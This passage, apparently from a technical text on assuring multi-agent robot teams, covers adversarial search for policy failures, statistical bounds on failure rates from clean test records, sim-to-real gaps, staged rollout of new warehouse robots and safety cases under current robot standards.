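Most runs in random testing cover situations that the robots handle easily. A search instead uses the results so far to choose the next test. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced a search called MADRID in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* and tested it on TiZero, a set of policies for simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days and was the strongest system for this game. Its policies control the ten outfield players separately but share one set of weights.

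MADRID looks for starting positions from which TiZero plays worse than some other policy would. It keeps a table with 160 areas of the pitch, according to where the ball starts, and 51 comparison policies. Of these, 48 are earlier versions of TiZero and three are simple bots that come with the game. Each cell holds the worst position found so far. The search repeats the following steps 5,000 times:

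1. Pick a stored position and move the players and the ball slightly at random.
2. Let the comparison policy play against TiZero from there, and let TiZero play against itself, for 128 time steps. Do this four times.
3. Work out how much better the comparison policy did.
4. Store the new position if its cell is empty or holds a smaller difference.

The difference in step 3 is an estimate of *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible play:

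estimated regret = V(comparison, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the average score over the four repeats, where a repeat scores 1 if the first-named team scores a goal, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores. Comparing two policies helps to separate mistakes from hopeless positions. If a weaker policy scores a goal from the same start, TiZero could have done better.

In about 90% of the positions that MADRID stored, a policy that is weaker overall outperformed TiZero. Some of TiZero's players shot into their own goal without being under pressure. Others passed to teammates who were clearly offside, or ran back and forth aimlessly. TiZero's players also always sprint, and three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them. On random positions, TiZero did slightly better on average than the comparison policies, so a random test would have revealed little about these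 faults.

The search keeps only the positions where TiZero does badly, so the 90% doesn't mean that it plays badly 90% of the time. Some positions may have been stored by luck, because the search uses only four repeats and keeps the highest result in each cell. The positions may also be unlikely to arise in a real match. A tester should rerun each one many times and check whether it can occur in practice.

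Samvelyan and colleagues varied the players' positions but kept the same players, so their study found faults in a familiar team. The warehouse version would need to include the team configuration in the table, perhaps by replacing the areas of the pitch with team size and software mix. The comparison policies could include a simple rule-based planner, and the score could be how many seconds the exit stays blocked. A cell where the planner clears the exit but the learned policies don't would be worth investigating.

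Search does not always beat random testing. Gross and colleagues tested a method that selects starting situations where the agents' reward estimates disagree. They defined a failure as a score in roughly the worst 5% of random episodes. In a game with a speaker and a listener, each with its own network, random testing produced 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes (5%), and their method combined with a genetic search produced 1,008 in 4,444 (23%). In one game with three agents that shared a network, adding their method to random testing lowered the failure rate from 5% to 3.4%, while a genetic search alone raised it to 20.7%. In a third game, where the starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in scores, no method made a useful difference.

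Their method examines only the start of an episode, so it misses disagreements that develop later. *FairTest* (2026) describes a competing method, MASTest, which instead changes the agents' actions at critical moments during a run. It is sensible to try more than one search method, because a search that finds no failures may have covered the wrong cases.

### What a clean record proves

To estimate how often accidents will happen, the tester has to return to random runs that reflect normal use. Often none of these runs will fail, and the tester then has to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

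Let p be the chance that a run ends in failure. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, and 3/n is called the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%.

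| Runs without a failure | Rate could still be as high as | Failures at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
| 1,800 | 1 in 600 | 17 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days |

The second row covers the 1,800 collision-free episodes of Gadipudi and colleagues, in which simulated agents crossed an arena without a safety filter. The true collision rate may be far lower than 1 in 600, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish these possibilities. Without the 600 episodes with only one agent, the bound rises to 1 in 400, or 25 collisions a day.

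Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. Doing this separately for each of the 504 configurations takes about 151 million runs. If each simulated run takes one second of computing, all of them would take nearly five years on one processor but less than two days on a thousand. On a real floor, with runs of ten minutes, the 300,000 runs for one configuration would take almost six years.

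A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 470,000 runs to support the same claim. If the engineers change the policy in response, the count starts again at zero because the earlier runs tested the old policy.

Butler and Finelli's study for NASA, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that extrapolating from the rate at which repairs have reduced failures so far doesn't save enough testing time. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy of such a system until it failed would take over a million years on average. With extrapolation, finding the last necessary repair alone would still take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

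A warehouse can usually accept a higher failure rate than an aircraft's flight control, and simulators of simple robots can run much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli doubted that faster testing could help much with life-critical real-time systems. The 151 million runs are therefore feasible, unlike the tests in their examples, as long as the simulator is accurate enough for the result to matter.

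### When runs count for less than they seem

The 1,800 episodes came from six settings, each run with three random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random number generator) and 100 episodes per seed. Pooling all the episodes gives a valid bound on the average failure rate in service if the robots meet the same six settings equally often. Each setting has only 300 episodes, so its failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100. In such studies, each seed usually stands for a separately trained policy. If that is the case here, an operator who installs one of these policies has only 100 episodes without a failure as evidence for it, and its failure rate could be as high as 3 in 100.

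The pooled bound is even weaker evidence about the training method. If three training runs all produce safe policies, as many as 63% of future runs could still produce unsafe ones, because at that rate three safe runs would occur about 5% of the time (0.37³). A thousand more episodes with the same three policies would not change this. Similarly, if twenty test partners cause no problems, up to about 14% of similar partners could still cause one, however often the robots meet each of the twenty.

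Repeating a seed in the simulator can be worse than useless. If the policies and the simulator are deterministic, the same seed reproduces the same run exactly, so 1,000 seeds repeated 300 times are 1,000 runs and not 300,000. Runs can also be partly dependent, for instance when they all replay the orders of the same few days. A rule of thumb from survey statistics is to divide the number of runs by

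1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of 300 and a correlation of only 0.1, 300,000 runs are worth about 9,700. The bound then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,200.

When Gross and colleagues compared average rewards, they ran 25 repetitions of 1,000 episodes for each testing method. They treated each repetition as one sample because the episodes within it were not independent.

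When the budget is small, testers have to pool results, and the best way to do so depends on what they want to know. To estimate the site's total accidents in a year, they can sample each configuration in proportion to how often it will occur. A team that is in use 0.1% of the time then gets 300 of 300,000 runs, which at best can show that its accident rate is below 1 in 100. But people who work a whole shift alongside that team face its accident rate, not the yearly average. Rare but dangerous teams therefore need a minimum number of runs of their own.

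### Probably approximately correct guarantees

Some papers offer a "PAC" (*probably approximately correct*) guarantee. Here, this means that the test's upper bound ε on the failure rate is correct with probability at least 1 − β. "Approximately" refers to the small failure rate, at most ε, that may remain, and "probably" to the chance, at most β, that the test was unrepresentative and the bound is wrong. The rule of three is a simple case, with β = 5% and ε = 3/n.

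The general theory adds a correction for choosing among several candidates. If engineers test twenty policies and install one with a clean record, an unsafe policy has had twenty chances to pass by luck. To keep the total risk of this at β, each of K candidates needs

n = ln(K/β) / ε

clean runs. With K = 20 and the same limit of 1 in 100,000, that is about 600,000 runs per policy instead of 300,000.

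Testing more configurations also increases the number of runs each one needs. If all 504 configurations had a failure rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 100,000, about 25 of them would pass a test that requires 300,000 runs without a failure. For 95% confidence that no configuration above the limit passes, each needs about 920,000 runs without a failure, or 465 million in total.

PAC methods can also use near misses. In *Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees*, Margapuri, Kazanjian and Kosaraju (2025) simulate a team many times with random disturbances of limited size. For each run, they record the smallest safety margin between any two agents, or zero if there is a violation. They apply Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far the average over random runs is likely to differ from the true average. Engineers need to know only the maximum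 size of the disturbances, not their exact distribution.

The guarantee holds for the number of agents in the simulation and for disturbances drawn in the same way as the simulated ones. A separate theoretical bound in the same paper sums the risk over all pairs of agents, so going from twenty robots to thirty would multiply the bound by about 2.3 even if the risk per pair stayed the same.

No guarantee of this kind can cover a team that the sampling left out. Two fleets could behave identically in every tested configuration but differ in an untested one. For example, with thirty robots and both kinds of software, one fleet might work perfectly while the other always blocks the exit. Both fleets produce the same test data, so any formula that uses only those data gives them the same bound. A bound loose enough to be true for the fleet that blocks the exit is useless for the one that works.

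To say anything about the missing team, the engineers need a further assumption that connects it to the teams they tested. One example is the coverage assumption of Gadipudi and colleagues, that every situation is at most C times as likely in service as in the test. The failure rate in service is then at most C times the rate in the test. Suppose the thirty-robot mixed team made up 1% of the test runs and is in use throughout December. C is then at least 100, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate in the test gives a bound of 1 in 1,000 at best for December.

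### Simulating rare events

When failures are very rare, testers can make them more common in the simulator and correct for it afterwards. This is called *importance sampling*. Each failure counts with a weight:

weight = probability of the run in service / probability of the run in the test

Suppose a robot breaks down at the main crossing in one run out of 10,000. The testers make it break down there in half of their runs, so each resulting collision has a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2) = 1/5,000. If 1,000 runs produce 50 such collisions, the estimated rate is

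(50 / 1,000) × (1/5,000) = 1 in 100,000

Ordinary testing would need about 100,000 runs to see one collision of this kind.

An alternative called *splitting* breaks a rare accident into more common stages. For example, the braking strips of two robots might overlap in one run out of 100. The testers save those moments and restart the simulation from them many times. In one restart out of 50, the gap falls below 20 centimetres. The testers save these moments too and restart from them, and one in 20 of these restarts ends in contact. Multiplying the three fractions gives 1 in 100,000 again, and no stage needs more than a few thousand runs. The restarts must contain some randomness, such as sensor noise or late messages, because otherwise all restarts from the same moment would end the same way.

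Both methods can give a precise answer that is badly wrong. In the first example, the estimate depends on the figure of one breakdown in 10,000 runs. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and more simulation won't reveal the error. The weights can also vary so much that one or two runs determine the result.

A more serious problem is that an accident can happen in a way the testers didn't expect. The extra breakdowns at the crossing take up half of the runs, leaving fewer in which to discover that newcomers and original robots block the exit after an alarm. Splitting on the gap between robots can also miss this, because robots can block an exit while keeping a safe distance from each other.

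It therefore makes sense to search for failures before estimating their rates. The search can show which situations deserve extra runs, but not how often those situations occur. Testers must find that out separately, from a source such as the site's logs, which don't exist for a team that has never been on the floor.

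## Moving from simulation to physical robots and into service

A simulated failure rate applies to a real floor only to the extent that the simulated robots behave like the real ones. No operator can run physical robots 300,000 times, so physical trials are mainly for finding out how far to trust the simulator.

### How much worse real robots do

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, describes the difference between simulation and reality as many separate gaps. For example, a simulator can have the right friction but the wrong radio delay.

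Timing is a particular problem for teams. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small vehicles to build structures together from blocks and ramps. In their training simulator, all robots finish each action at the same moment. A real robot might take a second to move one block's length from a standstill, but less if it is already rolling, so the robots get out of step. A robot working alone would only arrive late, but two robots that take turns at a doorway could both go at once. In a more realistic simulator with uneven timing, the success rate on a cooperative building task fell from 97% to 47%.

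The group then retrained the policies from situations collected in the realistic simulator, which raised the rate to 67%. Adding random action failures to training raised it to 77%. Each of these three lower figures comes from only 30 episodes. The researchers measured the drop between two simulators, though they call it a gap between simulation and reality. They used the physical robots only for demonstrations.

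Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured collisions on physical hardware in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*. They trained policies to drive 1:18-scale model cars and tested three cars at a time. The cars had 0.37 collisions per 100 metres in the training simulator, 2.10 in a "digital twin" (a simulator fitted to recordings of the real cars) and 4.49 with the physical cars in the laboratory. That is roughly one collision every seven 18-second runs in the training simulator and almost two per run in the laboratory. Average speed barely changed, so an operator who monitored only throughput would have missed the increase in collisions.

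The training simulator applied each action directly, while the digital twin and the physical cars used an extra controller to follow a planned path. Only the figures for the digital twin and the physical cars are therefore directly comparable. Results varied so much over the 27 runs in each setting that the difference between those two figures could partly be due to chance.

The policies had been trained with four cars. When the group tried five in the laboratory, the cars collided so often that staff had to keep intervening, so the published tests used three. The group doesn't report a simulation with five cars, so it is unclear whether the extra car or the real hardware caused the collisions.

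### Five robots and a fire exit

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested the same team in two simulators, with a model checker and with physical robots. At the University of Bristol, five robots worked in an arena 3.7 metres square that represented a public cloakroom. Each robot wandered at random until it found one of three carriers, small platforms for coats and bags, then lifted it and wandered on until it reached the delivery area. The robots followed hand-written rules, so the study is not evidence about learned policies.

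The safety requirements came from earlier work on AERoS, a process for assuring the behaviour of robot swarms:

- No robot may enter the red zone at the fire exit, which measures 85 by 185 centimetres.
- No more than one robot may enter the amber zone, a 50-centimetre margin around the red zone.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. A robot counts as stationary if it hasn't moved for over ten seconds.

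How strict the crowding rule is depends on team size. One stationary robot is 20% of a team of five, so the rule allows none. A team of thirty could have two.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, each lasting 200 simulated seconds. In this simulator, robots always detected objects correctly, and carriers were removed once delivered. The researchers also ran ten trials in a detailed simulator that included realistic physics and sensor noise, using the same control code as the physical robots. They then turned the results of both simulations into models for PRISM, a model checker, which examines every path through a model and calculates how likely an event is. Finally, they ran five trials with physical robots and tracked them with a separate camera system.

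Robots broke the exit rule at every level. In the model built from the simple simulation, a robot was in the red zone in 14 of 200 one-second time steps. The table compares the detailed simulation with the physical robots.

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
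| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

One violation in five trials is enough to disprove a rule that robots never enter a zone. But even if all five trials had been free of violations, up to 45% of future trials could still have contained one. Five trials are also too few to show how much worse the physical robots were. Abeywickrama and colleagues report only averages, so the difference between 73 and 46 seconds could partly be chance. The cameras also lost sight of robots, for example when one was under a carrier. In the worst case they recorded a robot's position only 79% of the time, and the longest gap was 22.8 seconds.

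The largest difference, a factor of four, was in the time that several robots spent in the amber zone together. If this difference is not due to chance, the simulator was least accurate about the situations that matter most for a team.

Model checking can reveal cases that simulations missed, but the researchers built these models from averaged simulation data, so the models could not contain behaviour that the simulations lacked. Their agreement with the simulations is therefore not independent evidence. The models did show that robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their job, which the researchers say could lead to livelock. They plan to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour.

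The robots also broke the crowding rule in the simple simulation, but the detailed simulation and the physical trials didn't test it.

A hand calculation could have predicted the exit problem. If five robots were spread randomly over the arena, at least one would be in the red zone for roughly 90 of the 200 seconds. The robots had no rule to avoid the exit, and the researchers suggest marking it with a radio beacon. *DOTS* (2022), which introduced these robots, had already warned that simulation can't guarantee the safety of a general-purpose controller.

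### Eight drones outdoors

Outdoor tests of robot teams are rare. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on robot swarms from the last five years of four conferences. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and 1% tested more than three drones outdoors. The lack of outdoor tests matters less for warehouse robots, which work indoors, but a typical warehouse also differs from a laboratory with motion-capture cameras and a good network.

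The group's own drones carried a safety check that works without a central controller. Every half second, each drone does the following:

1. It calculates a box that should contain every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its measured position and velocity.
2. It broadcasts the box to the other drones.
3. It checks whether any box it receives overlaps its own, ignoring boxes that have expired.
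4. If two boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear.

To test this, the group ordered all the drones in a flight to the same point at the same height. The drones detected and avoided all 140 forced collisions, with an average warning of 3.2 seconds. The total of 140 counts each drone's flight separately and includes six flights with eight drones at once. Drones in the same flight received the same order, so the 140 cases are not independent. An assessor would also want to know the shortest warning.

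A complete check took about 500 to 520 milliseconds, of which the radio accounted for 300 to 500. In the final version, calculating the box took about 5 milliseconds. The processor could in theory have handled nearly 4,000 drones, but the radio network would have failed with far fewer.

Several things had to change before the method worked on real drones:

- The original Python code was too slow, so the group rewrote it in C++ with a simplified model of how a drone moves.
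- Central checking was too unreliable over the drones' lightweight radios, so each drone had to do its own.
- The calculation of the box had a limit of 5 milliseconds but took up to 16, because the program began another round of refinement whenever any time was left. The new version first estimates how long the next round will take.
- Only about 60% of messages arrived, whereas the simulator had assumed a perfect network.

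If each message has an independent 40% chance of being lost, at least one of five gets through with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. For all five to count, the last one has to arrive before the collision:

4 × (time between messages) + radio delay ≤ look-ahead time

With half a second between messages and a four-second look-ahead, the delay must be no more than 2 seconds, but the longest delay in the second round of flights was 2.8 seconds. If every message took that long, only three could arrive in time, and the probability that at least one did would fall to 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. Phillips and colleagues' published formula has the wrong sign for the delay, so it would allow a drone with a slower radio to send messages less often.

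The check is attractive for mixed teams because it doesn't depend on shared conventions, though it requires every robot to broadcast its box. All eight drones had the same hardware and software. The method would also need adjusting for a warehouse. The drones allowed for a position error of 1.5 metres, which would make robots in neighbouring lanes stop each time they passed. Two robots that brake and wait in an aisle are deadlocked, whereas an operator can easily separate hovering drones.

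### Bringing in the ten newcomers

An operator can introduce the ten newcomers in stages, each exposing people and goods to a little more risk. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, supports limiting a system's operating conditions and monitoring it in service. It gives no plan for a robot fleet, so the stages and limits below are illustrations.

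| Stage | What happens | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | The newcomers' policy receives copies of the original robots' observations. Software records the actions it chooses, but no robot carries them out. | In a head-on meeting, the policy chooses the side that the other robot takes. |
| Fenced area | Newcomers and original robots drive with dummy loads and no people inside. Testers switch robots off, block messages and sound the alarm. | Two braking strips overlap, the marked exit route isn't clear after 30 seconds, or robots take 50% longer to pass each other than in simulation. |
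| A few mixed pairs | Two newcomers work with four original robots in one part of the warehouse, at no more than 1.7 metres per second. | Any limit from the fenced area is broken, or robots get stuck more than once an hour each. |
| Full fleet | The operator adds two newcomers a week to the original twenty. | Any earlier limit is broken, or a crossing carries over 90% of the traffic it can handle. |

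In this example, the plan would stop at the first stage, before any newcomer had driven. The recorded actions would show the newcomers' policy moving left where the original robots keep right. The operator could then load the original policy onto the newcomers, or have them retrained to keep right and start the plan again.

Observation can't show how the original robots would react to a newcomer, because none of the newcomer's actions are carried out. The fenced area is for testing those reactions. A slow pass is harmless in itself, but it is a reason to stop because it shows that the simulator is wrong about something, and the estimates of rare accidents depend on the same simulator.

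The traffic limit is meant to prevent sudden queues, which collision counts would not warn the operator about. At the crossing that can pass ten robots a minute, a fleet of 24 would send 9.6 a minute, so the operator would stop adding robots before a queue formed.

The operator should write down the limits before each stage begins, because they will be tempting to relax once it is under way. If the robots break a limit, the operator should return to the last team that passed and find the cause before continuing.

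Passing all four stages doesn't show that accidents are rare. After twenty alarm drills without a blocked exit, the failure rate could still be about 14%.

### Changes that need new tests

A robot team will change after it passes its tests. Farrell and colleagues point out that operating outside a test's assumptions can invalidate its results, and they recommend designs that let engineers repeat only the affected checks. As another illustration, the rules for the warehouse might look like this.

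| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A retrained policy, however brief the training | Everything, because the network may act differently in any situation |
| A new version of the safety layer | Spacing, exit clearance and deadlocks, with every listed team |
| Other software on the robots | Reaction time, then spacing if it has increased |
| An update that reaches only some robots | The mixture of old and new versions |
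| A new robot model or sensor | Every team that includes it, starting in the fenced area |
| New racking, or packing stations in a new place | Radio links, traffic at crossings and exit clearance |
| A replacement of the same model with the same software | Only the robot itself, if all robots share one policy |

A software update can be dangerous even if it doesn't change the policy. If a new logging program raises the reaction time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs another 40 centimetres to stop. In a real example from Phillips and colleagues, a calculation took three times as long as planned.

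The simplest way to avoid mixed versions is to park the whole fleet during an update. If the new version causes problems, all the robots should go back to the old one together.

Robots also change without any update. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, notes that wear changes how a robot moves. If worn brakes slow a warehouse robot by 0.8 metres per second every second instead of 1, its stopping distance grows from 2.6 to 3.1 metres. The braking strips would then be half a metre too short, so the robots need regular brake tests. *Position* proposes that robots keep learning in service. This could help them adapt to wear, but each new set of weights would be another untested policy.

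### Detecting an unfamiliar team

Some changes will get past these rules, such as when a technician installs the wrong software version on one robot. If the robots already broadcast the version of their safety layer, they could add their model and software version, and the others could compare these with a list of tested teams. No robot receives messages from the whole floor, so a separate counter at the charging stations would have to check the team's size. These checks would catch most changes in membership but not worn brakes or new racking.

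A learned detector could catch changes that aren't on any list. In *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024) trained a network to compress a whole team's observations into a small set of numbers and then reconstruct them. The reconstruction gets worse when the observations differ from those in training. They set the alarm threshold at the average training error plus three standard deviations. When the network had trained with one to three simulated robots, the error exceeded the threshold with four and with five. The error also exceeded the threshold in a cooking game when one player received only random noise as its observations.

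These errors were averages over many observations, so the test doesn't show how quickly a robot could raise the alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution and each robot checks at every step, five times a second, chance alone would trigger about 24 false alarms per robot per hour, or 730 across a fleet of thirty. Waiting until the error has been high for several seconds would reduce false alarms, but two robots approaching head-on may have only one second to react. The detector might also miss a newcomer that keeps left, since its observations can look normal until it blocks another robot.

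Once robots detect an unfamiliar team, they need a safer mode. Jayalath and colleagues suggest halting safely or taking other suitable action. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a design by Musau and colleagues that passes control from a learned policy to a safety controller when it predicts danger a short time ahead. A fleet could use both an unfamiliar team and predicted danger as triggers, because either can occur without the other.

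For the warehouse, the safer mode could be a lower speed limit. Some robots may miss the signal to switch, so the limit has to work even if only one of two approaching robots obeys it. A limit of 1.7 metres per second is too high, because the robots can stop in time only if both have slowed down. With a limit of 1.4 metres per second, the slowed robot needs 1.4 metres to stop and the one still at full speed needs 2.6. These distances add up to exactly the 4 metres at which the robots detect each other, so a real limit should be lower to leave a margin.

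Slowing down doesn't settle which robot goes first, so the safer mode also needs a fixed right-of-way rule or a central controller that can take over. Testers should try it with some robots in each mode and with the fire alarm ringing, because robots that stop where they are may block the exit.

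## Writing the safety argument and meeting standards and law

Each test or trial provides evidence on one question about the robots. A *safety case* combines this evidence in a written argument that the team is safe enough for a stated use, so that an assessor can check whether the evidence supports that conclusion. Makers and operators must also meet standards and laws, but most of these cover individual machines and contain little about teams.

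### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a common structure with three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the warehouse, one small piece might look like this:

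- Claim: two robots that meet head-on stop before they touch.
- Evidence: in brake tests from 1.7 metres per second, every robot stopped within 2 metres.
- Argument: the robots detect each other at 4 metres, which leaves each of them 2 metres to stop in.

The argument works only if the other robot also detects at 4 metres, keeps to the speed limit and brakes. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, has a separate symbol for assumptions like these. A new robot joining the team can make one of these assumptions false.

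According to Lee and colleagues, traditional safety cases in aviation or nuclear power rely on a stable design whose failures engineers can list in advance. Once engineers have validated the system, the safety case mostly holds until the design changes. Lee and colleagues are mainly concerned with generative AI, where a supplier may update a model without telling the company that uses it. A warehouse that buys robots from two suppliers could have the same problem.

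### AMLAS and AERoS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for assuring a single learned component. For a camera system that recognises people, engineers first decide what the system must do for the robot to be safe. They turn this into measurable requirements, such as the share of people it may miss. They then specify and collect the training data, train the network, verify it, and test it as part of the robot. Each of the six stages produces one part of the safety case.

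The method assumes supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples collected beforehand. Robots trained together by trial and error have no such fixed set. Much of their training data comes from their teammates' behaviour, so a description of the data would have to include the teammates.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, adapted AMLAS to robot swarms. Their example is the cloakroom from the Bristol trials.

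| Stage | What the engineers do | Example from the cloakroom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Identify hazards and set safety requirements for the whole swarm | Robots must not block critical paths |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable limits | Less than one collision a day above 0.5 metres per second when nothing is faulty |
| 3. Data | Specify what the tests must cover and what each robot can know | A robot gets data only from robots within 5 metres |
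| 4. Behaviour | Design each robot's rules and test the resulting swarm | Limit the robots' speed or give them a camera to detect obstacles |
| 5. Verification | Check the behaviour against every safety requirement | Simulate motor faults, and use a mathematical model to study how long robots stand still |
| 6. Deployment | Record likely differences between tests and reality, then test the physical swarm | Use a controlled storage area, with a way to shut down all the robots |

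AERoS deals with behaviour that is hard to predict because many robots interact, rather than because a machine learned it, as in AMLAS. AERoS requirements therefore apply to the whole swarm. Engineers can write the robots' rules by hand or let a program evolve them, and they set separate limits for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst case.

AERoS leaves learning by individual robots to other methods, such as AMLAS. The thirty warehouse robots both learn and interact, so neither method fully covers them. An engineer could combine the team-level requirements from AERoS with the data and training stages from AMLAS, but would still have to add rules for learning by trial and error.

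The AERoS paper doesn't include a worked example of the whole process. One safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked all but one of them in a simulated laboratory 4 metres square. When they later tested physical cloakroom robots, the robots broke the fire exit rule. Checking against the requirements exposed a real problem, but nobody has yet shown that following all six stages leads to a safe swarm.

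Some of the example requirements would also be hard to apply. One allows serious collisions to increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the swarm loses communication. If the swarm normally has one such collision a day, the limit is one extra collision in 1,000 days. By a rough calculation, detecting an increase that small would take about five million simulated days with the fault and as many without it. A more practical requirement allows one trained person to monitor 5 to 20 robots, so a fleet that grows from 20 to 30 needs a second supervisor.

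None of the example requirements covers robots that run different software. In their June 2026 report, Farrell and colleagues still describe assuring autonomous systems as an unresolved problem, and they list mixed or self-reconfiguring robot teams among the difficulties.

### A safety case for twenty robots plus ten

Suppose engineers have retrained the ten newcomers to keep right. The fleet still contains two policies from separate training runs, and the operator wants to put it into service. The main claim might be:

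*Up to twenty original robots and ten newcomers, all with current software, are safe enough to carry shelves on this floor at up to 1.7 metres per second.*

This wording excludes shared beams and mixtures of old and new software versions, and reduces the number of teams testers must cover. With between 10 and 30 robots on the floor, there are 11 possible sizes for a team of originals only, 21 for a mixed team and one for a team of newcomers only. With three possible radio-link states, that makes 99 configurations, compared with 504 on the longer list.

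Five smaller claims support the main one. The evidence in the table is what the operator would need, not what anyone has collected.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that an unfamiliar robot could break |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing: the braking strips of two robots never overlap | Brake and detection tests on every robot, and a certified function that limits speed and stops the robot | Every robot detects others at 4 metres and stops within 2 |
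| Exit: the marked route is clear within 30 seconds of an alarm | Simulated alarms for all 99 configurations, then drills with physical robots | Every robot receives the alarm and follows the same right-of-way rule |
| Blockages: one supervisor can free robots as fast as they get stuck | Records from trials with mixed teams, showing at most 30 calls an hour | The robots settle most meetings without help |
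| Membership: only teams on the tested list can drive at full speed | Trials in which testers add a robot with the wrong software or one robot too many | Every robot reports its model and version correctly |
| Simulation: the simulator is accurate enough for the exit claim | Comparisons of passing times, lost messages and alarm drills with the physical fleet | The simulated robots have the same policies, bodies and sensors as the real ones |

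The spacing claim would still hold after another round of training, because it doesn't depend on what the policies learned. But it holds only if the robots can detect each other early enough to stop. If racking at a corner hides two robots from each other until they are 2 metres apart, they can stop in time only at speeds of about 1.1 metres per second or less. An assessor should ask for a lower speed limit at that corner or reject the claim.

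The exit claim needs the most testing. Suppose the operator will accept a blocked exit in at most one in 1,000 alarms. Testing each of the 99 configurations in about 7,600 simulated alarms, and rejecting any that blocks an exit even once, gives 95% confidence that no configuration above this limit passes. That is about 750,000 alarms in total, all simulated with one robot out of action. The drills on the real floor are used to check the simulator.

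Suppose somebody borrows a robot from a third company, and it brakes only half as hard as the originals. From 1.7 metres per second it needs 3.4 metres to stop, and an original robot needs almost 2. Together they need 5.4 metres, but they detect each other at 4. The borrowed robot may also lack the alarm rule, and nobody has simulated it. It could break the assumptions behind all five claims, even though the other thirty robots have not changed.

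The membership claim is meant to prevent this, but checking the versions that robots broadcast works only if the other robots can tell a robot that isn't broadcasting from a shelf. A gate that admits only registered robots would be simpler and more reliable.

### Where a benchmark result fits

Suppose the supplier also reports that its training method scores highest on RWARE, the standard simulated warehouse. The operator can record this as a reason for choosing the method. It is also weak evidence that robots trained this way can deliver shelves.

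The score can't support the spacing claim, because the RWARE simulator prevents collisions, or the exit claim, because the benchmark has no fire alarm. The benchmark robots also trained together, while the warehouse fleet combines robots from two training runs. An assessor should reject any argument from the score to either claim, because that argument would hold only if policies, partners, floors and scoring rules made no difference.

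The safety case should include bad benchmark results as well as good ones. If robots running the same policies block each other on a simple grid, the operator should explain why this won't happen on the real floor. The operator can't do this if the supplier reports only its best scores.

### Updating the safety case when the team changes

A safety case can become out of date as soon as a new robot joins the team. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking the safety case's claims to monitors that run while the system works. If a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, the software marks the affected claim as reopened. Engineers then classify claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, and use the estimated cost of new evidence to plan repairs.

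In the warehouse, an unlisted software version would reopen the exit, blockage and simulation claims. Worn brakes would reopen the spacing claim and could also affect the simulation. The group has tried only the design phase of its method, on a scenario in which one robot inspects a nuclear store. It hasn't shown that the monitors would detect a change in a real fleet.

Reopening a claim also has to change what the robots may do. Otherwise the fleet would keep driving at full speed even though the document describes it as untested.

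### What the robot standards cover

Three standards are particularly relevant. Such standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding.

| Standard | Learned behaviour | Mixed fleets and changes of team | Main addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks | Sets requirements for protective functions, whatever software does the steering | Covers the truck's system and working area, but not conventions learned by trucks | The truck's manufacturer |
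| ANSI/A3 R15.08, for industrial mobile robots | Focuses on the hazards of the robot and its use, not on how a policy learned | Part 2 covers robots as part of a system on a particular site | The maker in Part 1, and whoever builds the system in Part 2 |
| UL 4600, for autonomous products | Asks for a safety case that includes machine learning | Written mainly for individual driverless vehicles | The developer of the product |

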